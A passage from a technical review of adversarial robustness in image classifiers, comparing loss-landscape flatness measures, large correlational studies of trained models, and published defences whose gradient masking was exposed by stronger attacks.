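| BIM | 95.2% | 99.2% | 84.3% | 97.1% |
| PGD | 91.8% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 97.0% |
| DeepFool | 91.4% | 86.1% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| C&W | 93.7% | 86.8% | 92.9% | 89.0% |

Vrabel and colleagues emphasise that their method does better on the more advanced attacks, which is true of C&W on both datasets but of DeepFool only on CIFAR-10. The comparison somewhat disadvantages their detector, which used one classifier for all the attacks, while the earlier methods had separate settings for each. Vrabel and colleagues attribute the weak results on FGSM to the fact that it only raises the loss for the correct class, whereas DeepFool and C&W also lower the loss for a particular wrong class, which produces a more distinct barrier.

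All five are standard attacks, and none of the reported tests uses an attacker who knows about the detector. Such an attacker could include the barrier in the attack's objective. With a reference image r, an altered image x′ and a target class y, the attack would minimise

L(x′, y) + the average over α of L((1 − α)r + αx′, y),

where α runs from 0 to 1 along the line. Both terms have usable gradients. A change of 8/255 to the image shifts the midpoint of the line by only 4/255, so flattening the barrier would be harder than fooling the network alone, but changes of that size are often enough to alter a standard network's output. Until someone tries this, the detector's accuracy applies only to attackers who ignore it.

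### From a pair of models to one model's robustness

A barrier in robust loss cannot be used to score the robustness of the model at either end, because the formula subtracts the two models' average robust loss, which is the part that depends on how robust they are. If one pair of models each have a robust loss of 1.5 with a peak of 2.5 on the path between them, and another pair each have a loss of 4.5 with a peak of 5.5, both barriers are 1.0, but the second pair is far easier to attack. Two completely vulnerable models can even have no barrier between them, as the adversarially trained path between ordinary models shows.

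A barrier also cannot help determine whether an attack on one of the models failed because it searched badly. Robust losses along a path are measured by running an attack, so if PGD fails on a model with masked gradients, the barrier measurement will contain the same error. Zhao and colleagues ran only ten steps of PGD on each network, so the true robust losses along their paths could be higher than measured at some points, and by different amounts.

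Barriers in input space come closer to describing a single model, since the weights stay fixed and only the images change. An evaluator could average them over thousands of image pairs and compare the averages between networks. Vrabel and colleagues compared types of image within one network, so the next step would be to measure the same barriers in networks already tested for robustness with strong adaptive attacks.

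## Comparisons across many trained models

A geometric measure can rank models by robustness only if it varies with robustness across many models. The experiments so far mostly compare a handful of networks. Larger studies have measured dozens or hundreds, and their results depend heavily on which models they include and how they define robustness.

### Flatness of the robust loss

During adversarial training, robust accuracy on the training images usually keeps rising after robust accuracy on test images has started to fall. This is called robust overfitting. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, asked whether models that avoid it lie in flatter parts of the weight-space landscape. Write R(w) for the robust loss at weights w, averaged over test images, and ν for a change to the weights. Their two measures are

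average-case flatness = average over ν of R(w + ν) − R(w),

worst-case flatness = max over ν of R(w + ν) − R(w).

Lower values mean a flatter landscape, despite the measures' names. The average-case measure uses ten random changes to the weights, and the worst-case measure uses a gradient search over the weights and images together. Both measures run PGD again on the changed network, because the worst perturbation for w may not be the worst for w + ν.

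Stutz and colleagues limit the change to each layer's weights to a fraction ξ of the weights' size, with ξ = 0.5 for random changes and 0.00075 for the worst case. If someone multiplies a layer's weights by 100 and cancels the effect elsewhere, the allowed changes grow by the same factor, so the measure stays the same. The largest Hessian eigenvalue, by contrast, depends on the scale of the weights. For one network, it fell from 1,990 to 505 when they scaled the weights up and rose to 7,936 when they scaled them down, though robustness did not change. Across models, this eigenvalue did not correlate with robustness.

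Stutz and colleagues' baseline was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD and no early stopping. For other models, they changed part of this recipe. TRADES penalises differences between the predictions on clean and attacked images, and AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) also trains against small harmful changes to the weights. Further variants used extra unlabelled images, label noise, different activation functions, or Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat regions. They also included pretrained models from RobustBench, but no defence known to mask gradients.

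| Training | Robust accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, training images | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| extra unlabelled images | 51.1% | 56.8% | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| AWP | 45.7% | 56.9% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| TRADES | 43.3% | 84.2% | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Entropy-SGD | 41.4% | 53.9% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| SiLU activation | 40.0% | 94.4% | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| label smoothing | 38.8% | 92.0% | 0.65 | 2.72 |
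| baseline | 37.2% | 89.3% | 1.21 | 6.48 |

Average-case flatness had a correlation of 0.85 with robust loss, compared with 0.54 for worst-case flatness and 0.27 for average-case flatness of the ordinary loss.

However, robust loss, unlike robust accuracy, depends on how confident the model is. A ten-class model that gives every class equal probability has a loss of about 2.3. When the robust loss is above that level, lowering it mostly makes the model less confident in its wrong answers. Label smoothing, which trains a model to be less confident, nearly halved the baseline's average-case flatness value but raised robust accuracy by only 1.6 points. Confidence probably accounts for part of the 0.85, since it affects both quantities.

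Stutz and colleagues list results for 19 training methods. Ranking these by robust accuracy under AutoAttack instead of by robust loss gives a correlation of about −0.72 with the average-case flatness measure, which is higher for sharper models, so sharper models still tend to be less robust. But the measure correlates more strongly, at about 0.87, with robust accuracy on the training images. It seems to track how closely a model has fitted its attacked training images at least as well as it tracks robustness.

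Results with early stopping support this reading. When Stutz and colleagues kept each run's best epoch instead of its last, the baseline's robust accuracy rose from 37.2% to 45.4%. The methods they had grouped as good, average and poor then had mean robust accuracies of 46.4%, 44.0% and 45.6%, so most of the original difference had come from overfitting. The early-stopped models were also flatter.

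### A study of 1,344 models

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, varied eight training choices systematically on CIFAR-10:

- architecture (ResNet-18 or one of two wide residual networks);
- training method (ordinary training, standard adversarial training, TRADES, or MART, which gives misclassified images more weight);
- one or ten attack steps during training;
- ordinary optimisation or AWP;
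- batch size (32, 64, 128 or 256);
- with or without data augmentation;
- with or without extra data;
- with or without early stopping.

Ordinary training has no attack steps to vary, so the combinations come to 1,344 models. Kim and colleagues attacked each one with ten-step PGD at 8/255. Their main target was the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images. The gap ranged from 0 to 70 points.

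They computed 17 measures on the training images, and eight of them again on attacked versions of those images. The measures cover the size of the weights, the margin of the predictions, the smoothness of the outputs, flatness in weight space, and the size of the gradients. They compared each measure with the gap using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that both quantities rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.6 means agreement on 80% of pairs.

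A single τ for all models can mislead because of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses across the combined groups. Suppose three models from one training method have measure values of 1, 2 and 3 and gaps of 40, 45 and 50 points, while three from another have values of 11, 12 and 13 and gaps of 5, 10 and 15 points. Within each method τ is 1, but across all six models it is −0.2.

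Kim and colleagues therefore calculated two further statistics. The first, which they took from earlier work on ordinary training, computes τ within each group of models that differ in only one choice, then averages over the groups. τ varied so much from group to group that they considered the average uninformative. Some of this variation is unavoidable, because the number of attack steps has only two options, so each group that differs in it contains two models and τ can only be 1 or −1. The second statistic, their own, computes τ over all the models that share one option for a given choice, then averages over that choice's options.

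The table gives τ over all models, both for the gap and for robust accuracy on the test images.

| Measure on training images | τ with the gap | τ with robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy on attacked images | −0.78 | −0.58 |
| probability margin on attacked images | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| largest change in predictions under attack (KL divergence) | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| largest output change per unit of input change | −0.23 | −0.40 |
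| length of the input gradient | −0.42 | −0.17 |
| average-case flatness of Stutz and colleagues | −0.36 | −0.42 |
| worst rise in ordinary loss within a weight radius | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| the same with a scale-invariant radius | 0.04 | 0.33 |

The two best predictors of the gap almost directly measure part of it. A model with low cross-entropy on attacked training images has high robust accuracy on them, which is the first term of the gap. Kim and colleagues conclude that pushing this loss too low harms robustness on new images. The most robust models had losses between 0.5 and 1.0.

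The length of the input gradient gave more independent information about the gap. Among models with nearly equal loss on attacked training images, its correlation with the gap (τ = −0.35) was the strongest of any measure. Models with longer gradients tended to have smaller gaps, so a shorter gradient is not always better. Gradient length and the margin measures also correlated with the gap in more than 100 RobustBench models across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

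Several other correlations nearly vanished when Kim and colleagues held the number of attack steps fixed. τ went from −0.45 to −0.15 for KL divergence, from −0.36 to −0.10 for average-case flatness, and from −0.23 to −0.01 for the largest output change per unit of input change. One likely reason is catastrophic overfitting, which can destroy robustness during one-step training. Under attack, a network that has collapsed this way fails on training and test images alike, so it has no gap between them, and its outputs change greatly. Mixing collapsed networks with sound ones could produce these correlations even if the measures were uninformative within each group. The correlation for cross-entropy on attacked images also weakened, from −0.78 to −0.47.

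Some other measures correlated more strongly with the gap among models that shared an architecture or training method. The product of the layers' weight norms had a τ of only 0.18 across all models, since larger networks have larger products, but 0.37 among models with the same architecture. Boundary thickness measures how far an input must move for the model's prediction to change from one class to another. It had almost no correlation with the gap overall, but a strong one among models from standard adversarial training, the only kind tested in the paper that introduced it.

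The common sharpness measures in the last two rows of the table did poorly whichever choice was fixed. Another weight-space measure, the reciprocal of the largest random weight change that raises the error rate by less than ten points, did much better, with a τ of 0.59 on attacked images, but much of this came from separating robust models from non-robust ones. If a model already fails on nearly every attacked image, changing its weights can hardly make it worse, so it scores as extremely flat. Among models with a loss of at most 1.5 on attacked training images, τ fell to 0.26.

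### A small gap does not make a model robust

A model can have a small gap between its robust accuracy on training and test images without being robust, as when an ordinary network scores 0% on both. Among robust models, Stutz and colleagues found a gap of 40.9 points for TRADES and 12.5 for Entropy-SGD, but TRADES had the higher robust accuracy on test images, at 43.3% against 41.4%.

This helps explain a puzzle in Kim and colleagues' table. Average-case flatness has a negative τ with both robust accuracy and the gap, so sharper models were less robust but also had smaller gaps. Non-robust networks can produce both results if they are sharp, since they have almost no gap. Stutz and colleagues also found that sharper models were less robust, but they found smaller gaps in flatter models. However, they measured the gap in loss and compared only adversarially trained networks.

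Robust accuracy was also much harder to predict than the gap. Kim and colleagues fitted linear regressions to the models with low loss on attacked training images, using that loss and one other measure at a time. These regressions explained 86% to 91% of the variation in the gap. The corresponding analysis explained only 4% to 48% of the variation in test robust accuracy, with 12% for average-case flatness. Kim and colleagues caution against using a better value on some measure to call one model better than another.

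### Scores meant to replace attack results

Two earlier papers by overlapping groups proposed scores for the robustness of a single model. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, applied the second-order approximation to the margin between the correct logit and the largest wrong one. Under this approximation, the model keeps the correct label if no allowed change to the image alters the margin by more than its starting value. They therefore proposed the average size of the entries of the margin's gradient J with respect to the image, and of the eigenvalues of its Hessian H, as an indicator of robustness that needs no attack.

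They tested the indicator on pairs of published networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 pair had similar loss surfaces in weight space, but the robust network's surface was much flatter in input space. Across 100 MNIST images, the absolute values of J's entries summed to about 500 for the ordinary network and about 50 for the robust one. For H, the sums were 1.26 and 0.53. Comparing one robust network with one vulnerable network cannot show whether the indicator would rank models in between. None of the networks was a known case of gradient masking.

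Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the indicator would not rank networks reliably. Yu, Liu and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a penalty on J, which made J about ten times smaller than in an ordinary network and H about three times smaller. These reductions are at least as large as those in the adversarially trained network. Yet the penalised network had only 26.7% accuracy under an iterated attack with changes of 0.3, while the adversarially trained one had about 88%. The comparison is rough because the reductions may have been measured against different ordinary networks. But the indicator also leaves out the starting margin, so dividing all the logits by ten would improve its value without changing any of the network's decisions.

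The second proposal corrects for logit scale. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, define the score

ψ(x) = 1 / max over δ in S of KL(P(x), P(x + δ)),

where KL measures the difference between the model's outputs for the original and altered images. To compute P, they divide the logits by the largest absolute value among them, add 1 to each, and divide by the sum. Multiplying the logits by a constant therefore has no effect on ψ in theory, and almost none in their tests. For an undefended network, scaling the last layer up or down by 100 moved ψ only from 58.3 to 59.5 or 57.9. Without the normalisation, the score ranged from 0.012 to 1,678.

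This study did include defences that mask gradients. Defensive distillation and gradient inhibition both make gradients vanish in the softmax and cross-entropy steps. The table compares ψ with accuracy under two thirty-step attacks, PGD on cross-entropy and C&W, which uses logits.

| CIFAR-10 network | PGD | C&W | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| no defence | 0.1% | 0.0% | 58.3 |
| defensive distillation | 72.3% | 0.0% | 60.5 |
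| gradient inhibition | 79.7% | 0.1% | 70.0 |
| adversarial training | 39.6% | 38.7% | 182.6 |

The score ψ correctly places both masked networks close to the undefended one. But finding the maximum in its formula takes gradient ascent over the allowed changes, so ψ is itself an attack with a different loss. If that search fails, the estimated maximum is too low and the score is too high. The C&W attack exposed the same two defences, so ψ probably detects them more because it avoids the softmax than because it measures geometry.

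Comparisons between architectures were also less reliable than comparisons within one. On MNIST, an undefended convolutional network scored 93.8 and a weakly defended fully connected one scored 80.4, although the second was slightly more accurate under both attacks. *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* gives two scores for an undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 67.9 in one experiment and 110.9 in another. The next section covers CLEVER, another attack-free score, which uses sampled gradients to estimate a safe distance.

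### Adversarially trained models that look sharper

Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019) expected adversarial training to flatten the weight-space loss landscape, but found in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries* that it made the landscape sharper. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned three copies for 200 epochs each on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. They used FGSM for one copy, PGD for another, and stAdv, which shifts the positions of pixels instead of changing their colours, for the third. In plots of the loss along two directions scaled to the size of the network's filters, the original model had the smoothest surface and the FGSM copy had the sharpest, followed by the PGD copy and then the stAdv copy.

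The FGSM-trained copy may also have gradient masking. Its accuracy was 75.23% under FGSM but 12.11% under PGD, so the single-step result greatly overstated its robustness. The PGD-trained copy's accuracy fell much less, from 60.52% under FGSM to 51.20% under PGD.

These plots do not refute the link between flatness and robustness that Stutz and colleagues found, for several reasons. Prabhu and colleagues compared four models by eye, and they warn that fine-tuning may produce a different landscape than adversarial training from scratch does. Stutz and colleagues also argue that the study underestimated robust loss because it did not attack the network again at each point on the plot. Their own plots show how unreliable visual comparisons can be. Training with smaller batches made a network more robust, but its surface looked less flat. The AWP network's surface looked flat in random directions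 and very sharp in adversarial ones.

### The geometry of internal representations

Other researchers examine how an attack moves a network's internal activations. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, compared 48 small fully connected networks, each trained on 1,000 MNIST images. Three had ordinary training. The other 45 covered three one-step attacks, five budgets and three random seeds. All three attacks follow the input gradient g, but they scale it differently:

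- FGSM uses ε·sign(g);
- the attack labelled ℓ2 uses ε·g/‖g‖₂;
- the attack labelled ℓ∞ uses ε·g/‖g‖∞, which changes only the most sensitive pixel by the full ε.

For 1,000 test images, the researchers recorded the 64 activations in the last hidden layer before and after each attack, and mapped each set of activations to a point in three dimensions. Normalised displacement is the average distance an attack moves a point, divided by the median distance between two clean points. Neighbour recovery is the share of attacked points whose clean version is among their ten nearest clean points. Maximum mean discrepancy measures how much the distribution of attacked points differs from that of clean points.

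When Ismalej and colleagues tested each network on its own training attack, accuracy and geometry gave opposite rankings. At the second-largest budget, the ℓ∞-trained networks lost 8.9 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 18.6 for the FGSM-trained networks and 22.0 for the ℓ2-trained networks. But averaged over all three attacks, the ℓ∞-trained networks had the largest displacement, at 0.153, and the lowest recovery, at 0.55.

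However, the attacks differed greatly in strength. At that budget, the average ℓ2 length of the change was 1.33 for FGSM, 0.76 for the ℓ2 attack and 0.32 for the ℓ∞ attack. The ordinary networks lost 59.7 points under FGSM but only 12.7 under the ℓ∞ attack. When all the networks faced FGSM, accuracy was 72.1% for those trained on FGSM, 68.4% for those trained on the ℓ2 attack and 53.1% for those trained on the ℓ∞ attack, which matches the geometric ranking. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that the disagreement comes from the choice of attack. The reversal is therefore mainly evidence against comparing defences on different attacks.

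Some difference remains when both groups of networks face the same attack. Under FGSM at the largest budget, ℓ∞ training reduced accuracy loss about a quarter as much as FGSM training did, but reduced displacement more than half as much. The two measures can differ because displacement counts all movement, while accuracy changes only when an input crosses a decision boundary.

These measures describe activations, not the loss, so they can change independently of loss curvature. Activations may move a long way in directions that the last layer ignores, or a short way across a decision boundary. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* reports that adversarial training strongly reduces curvature in a ResNet-50, but "curvature" there means how sharply a sequence of internal representations bends, not the curvature of the loss. Displacement also depends on the attack.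 If a network's gradients round to zero, a one-step attack leaves the image unchanged, so the displacement is zero even if the network is vulnerable.

### Confounding and circular evidence

The training method can affect both flatness and robustness, so it confounds every comparison of this kind. For example, extra unlabelled images made Stutz and colleagues' network flatter and more robust. Flatness and robustness would then be correlated even if flatness contributed nothing to robustness. Kim and colleagues reduce the problem by holding one training choice fixed, but the other seven still vary. An experiment that changed flatness while keeping the data, the training loss and the degree of overfitting the same would give better evidence of whether flatness causes robustness.

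Both large studies use attack results, mainly from PGD, as the ground truth for judging landscape measures. This is circular, because the measures are meant to help where attacks are unreliable. Kim and colleagues chose ten-step PGD partly because some of their measures already used it, and partly because running AutoAttack on every model would have taken at least a year on six GPUs. They compared the two attacks on 30 RobustBench models and found a nearly linear relationship between the resulting gaps for 28 of them, but did not explain the two exceptions. PGD therefore seems an adequate substitute for AutoAttack on most adversarially trained networks, but less so on unusual defences.

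A masked defence could even strengthen a misleading correlation. For example, Walter and colleagues made a vulnerable ResNet-18 withstand PGD by scaling up its logits. A gradient search for the largest change in the network's predictions would probably fail as PGD did. In a study like that of Kim and colleagues, the network would then appear both smooth and robust, and so fit the trend well.

Other scores can change while a model's predictions stay the same. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows this for the relative sharpness that Walter and colleagues compute. Adding the same vector to every row of the last layer's weights leaves every probability unchanged but can make the score arbitrarily large. Opazo also tested safe distances based on this curvature alone, using five CIFAR-10 ResNets. For 24% of the model–image pairs, a change to the features within that distance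 raised the loss by more than the permitted 0.1, because the calculation ignores the gradient.

A designer who wants a model to look flat can exploit such weaknesses. If the logits of Stutz and colleagues' baseline were divided by 100, its loss would be close to 2.3 on every image, clean or attacked, and would stay there at nearby weights. Its average-case flatness would drop from 1.21 to nearly zero, making it the flattest model in their table, but its true robust accuracy would not change. Their limits on weight changes do not prevent this, because they correct only for rescalings that leave the outputs unchanged. No one designed the models in these studies to score well on the flatness measure, so a strong correlation among them does not guarantee that the measure will predict robustness in a model designed to score well on it.

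## Published defences that masked their gradients

Attack results are least reliable for models with masked gradients, and large comparative studies usually leave such models out. However, evaluators have used stronger attacks to break several published defences of this kind. Because the weakness of these defences is now known, they can be used to test whether examining the loss landscape would have revealed it earlier.

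### Four forms of masking

Athalye and colleagues describe three forms of masking that follow from a defence's design, which they call obfuscated gradients.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes an operation with no useful derivative. For example, rounding every pixel to one of eight levels makes the loss change in steps. The gradient is zero on each step, even if the loss rises from one step to the next towards an error.

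Defences that make random choices at test time, such as resizing the image by a random amount, produce stochastic gradients. Each run of the model has a different loss surface, so when an attack computes only one gradient per step, a step that raises the loss on one run may lower it on the next.

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence passes the image through a long chain of computations, because the gradient is a product with one factor for each stage. If each of 160 factors is one half, the product is about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The attack therefore cannot measure the slope of the loss surface, even though the slope is not zero.

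Saturated outputs have the same effect without a long chain. As in the earlier example of scaled logits, very high confidence flattens the loss surface around the image until the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero.

Attackers can get around each form of gradient masking in a different way. If gradients are shattered, an attacker can replace the operation that shatters them with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the defence is randomised, the attacker can average gradients over many random draws to find a usable direction. For long chains of computation, Athalye and colleagues search over a different set of variables, chosen so that the chain leaves the resulting images unchanged. Saturation usually disappears if the attack uses logits instead of probabilities.

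### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, all of which claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within each paper's original threat model.

| Defence | Form of masking | Original accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
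|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Image quilting and similar transformations (ImageNet) | shattered and stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | stochastic | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to make networks less linear because they believed linearity causes adversarial examples. The encoding made the loss change in jumps rather than smoothly, and their attack handled the jumps badly. They also used this attack for adversarial training, so the network learned to resist only weak attacks. Its accuracy under attack was 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

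The original evaluation of this defence already showed a sign of gradient masking. Adversarial examples made on a different network lowered the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%, even though an attacker with more information should never do worse.

The designers of random resizing made another mistake when they dismissed an attack on many random draws at once as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over random draws and fooled the classifier every time, even when they counted only attacks that worked in ten runs out of ten.

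The two defences without obfuscated gradients kept their claimed robustness. Both train on attacked images. One was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and the other was a variant with a much weaker claim of about 15% robustness at a smaller perturbation bound.

From these cases, Athalye and colleagues drew up five warning signs:

- a one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one;
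- an attack without access to the gradients succeeds more often than one with access;
- an attack with no limit on the size of its changes still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger bound does not raise the success rate.

All five come from attack results, so an evaluator can check them without measuring the loss landscape. Athalye and colleagues also urged designers to state a precise threat model, release their code and write an adaptive attack once the defence is final.

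Croce and Hein built AutoAttack partly to catch gradient masking, and it became the usual first test. Its core papers had about 2,500 citations by the end of 2023, according to *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024). But weak evaluations still get published. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, May 2024) describes a defence newly accepted at a leading security conference. The defence's evaluation code contained a bug, and changing one line reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. Carlini adds that the defence paper's own figures already contained the evidence that something was wrong.

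### Training that defeats only one-step attacks

Training can also mask gradients unintentionally. Adversarial training with PGD is slow because it needs many gradients for every image, so some researchers use FGSM, which needs only one. The network then learns to have a low loss at the single point that FGSM picks. It can do this by lowering the loss everywhere the attacker can reach, or by bending the loss surface so that following the gradient from the image doesn't lead to an error. Model B from the first section, whose gradient leads away from its errors, is a simple example of the second. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), which proposes metrics for gradient masking, cites an earlier description of this outcome as a "degenerate global minimum" of one-step training.

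In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. For about 23 epochs, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the FGSM loss. Then, within a single epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. This sudden collapse in PGD accuracy is called catastrophic overfitting.

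To see what happened to the landscape, they measured gradient alignment:

average over images and η of cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)).

Here η is a random change of up to ε in each pixel, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If the loss is linear throughout the allowed region, the measure is 1 and FGSM finds the worst change exactly. It is near 0 if the gradients are almost at right angles. The measure fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse.

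Alignment measures how far one can trust a single gradient step. It does not by itself show whether a network is robust, since an untrained ResNet-18 starts with a high alignment of about 0.85, while a network in Durgule's experiments withstood PGD even though its successive gradients agreed poorly.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the same collapse in a tiny network with one convolutional layer and four filters, where they could trace the cause. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies noise. On an ordinary image its outputs were mostly negative, so the ReLU units after it were off. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on and changed the direction of the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

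Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to FGSM training:

average over images and η of [1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))].

GradAlign depends only on the directions of the gradients, so a network cannot satisfy it by shrinking them. Training with GradAlign did not collapse even at a perturbation size of 32/255 or after 200 epochs, though it took about three times as long as plain FGSM training. Deliberately changing the shape of the loss surface prevented the collapse, which is fairly strong evidence that the shape matters.

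An earlier remedy was to start FGSM from a random point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion show that this helps because it shortens the average change, from 8/255 to the equivalent of about 7/255 per pixel, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Its proposers had thought it helped by making the training examples more varied. With early stopping, FGSM reached 45.60% robust accuracy with a random start and 45.35% with no randomness and a step of 7/255. With the full 8/255 step and no randomness, it reached only 36.35%. The random start did not remove the problem, since accuracy fell to 0% once the training bound reached 10/255.

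Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later simplified GradAlign in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*. Aligning the logits instead of the gradients halved the training time and worked better. They could then drop the alignment term and just add noise to the training images. An explicit penalty on the landscape is therefore enough to prevent the collapse, but it isn't necessary, though the noise may also keep the surface straighter.

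### Logit pairing and distorted loss surfaces

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed training a network to give similar logits to pairs of images. Adversarial logit pairing matches each image with its attacked version, and clean logit pairing uses two unaltered images. A related method, logit squeezing, penalises large logits. Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy under PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%.

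Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues retrained such models and tested them with stronger attacks in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). The table gives robust accuracy on MNIST when pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change by up to 0.3. The default PGD attack takes 40 small steps, and the tuned one takes 200 large steps.

| Training | Default PGD | SPSA | Tuned PGD, one start | Tuned PGD, 10,000 starts |
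|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 44.8% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| logit squeezing | 70.6% | 54.1% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 94.4% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The two methods that needed less compute gave almost no real robustness. The gradient-free attack SPSA provided some evidence of this, beating default PGD by more than 16 points, compared with about two points on the other two models. But SPSA was far from the strongest attack, so a gradient-free attack can expose masking and still greatly overestimate robustness.

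Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the loss around an image along two random directions. The models trained with logit pairing and logit squeezing had distorted loss surfaces that could contain many local maxima, which explains why the number of starting points mattered so much. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starts reached a loss high enough to guarantee an error. Unlike Mądry and colleagues, Mosbach and colleagues did not find that the final losses clustered tightly.

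Plots like these give reason to distrust an attack, but they do not show how much robustness the defence lacks. Adversarial logit pairing could also distort the loss surface, yet on MNIST it held up as well as adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, it kept 10.7% robust accuracy, compared with 7.3% for the best network from adversarial training alone. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether such small gains were real or another effect of the distorted surface.

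Results on larger images were worse. Accuracy under attack fell from 31.8% to 3.6% for a model that Kannan and colleagues had released for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Mosbach and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which Engstrom and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a model for the full dataset to 0.6%. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that Engstrom's group found a bumpier loss surface than in baseline models, with small gradients near the starting point. An evaluator who measured only the gradient at the image would have taken the small gradients as a sign of robustness.

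### CLEVER and its silent failures

The CLEVER score tries to avoid the weakness of attacks by estimating how far an attacker must go without running one. Let G be the gap between the correct logit and a particular wrong one. If the gradient of this gap is never longer than K within a distance R of the image, the gap cannot shrink by more than Kr over a distance r. The image is then safe from that class up to a distance of

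min(G/K, R).

For example, if the gap is 2 and the longest gradient has length K = 10, the safe distance is 0.2, as long as R is at least 0.2. Finding K exactly is too hard for a large network, so CLEVER computes gradients at many random points near the image and estimates K from them using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that an estimate of a bound is not a bound. Suppose a designer rounds a vulnerable network's input to 255 levels. The network behaves almost as before, but its gradient is now zero almost everywhere. Every sampled gradient is then zero, so the estimate of K is zero and the score rises to its maximum, R.

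CLEVER's theory does not cover functions that jump, so Goodfellow replaced each jump in the staircase with a narrow, steep ramp. If the ramps take up one ten-billionth of each step, then in exact arithmetic 20,000 random samples around a CIFAR-10 image have less than a 1% chance of landing on even one ramp in any of the image's 3,072 values. Rounding can cause similar failures without an added staircase. Goodfellow's most serious complaint is that users cannot tell from the score whether a model is robust or the estimate has failed.

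Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who developed CLEVER, replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that saturated probabilities do not affect CLEVER because it uses logits, and that its random samples are likely to escape a small region of masked gradients. When an operation had no derivative, they left it out of the gradient computation, as Athalye and colleagues do. They also stressed that CLEVER is for designers who know how their own network works.

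They tested this on an ImageNet network with two added transformations. The average score against the second most likely class was 0.142 without either transformation, 0.102 with colour depth reduced to three bits per channel, and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the transformations did not inflate the score. A strong attack on the same images found an average change of 0.206. This is an upper bound, and the scores were correctly below it.

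The reply addresses the staircase example but not the complaint about silent failures. Goodfellow had already accepted that someone who knows about the staircase can remove it. The corrected score works only if the evaluator identifies the operation that masks the gradient, and "likely to escape" is not a guarantee. The score also describes gradients of the network with the transformation partly removed, which may not match those of the network in use. An adaptive attack requires the same knowledge of the defence, but a successful one produces an adversarial example that anyone can check.

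### Ensemble everything everywhere

A more recent case began with evidence that looked unusually convincing. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence with two parts. The first makes copies of the image at four resolutions, from 32 × 32 pixels down to 4 × 4. It adds noise and small random changes of position, contrast and colour, then stacks the copies into one input. The second part combines predictions from several layers of the network with a rule called CrossMax:

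1. From each layer's logits, subtract that layer's highest logit.
2. For each class, subtract the highest remaining value that any layer gives it.
3. Score each class by its median across layers, or by a value at another fixed rank, such as the third highest.

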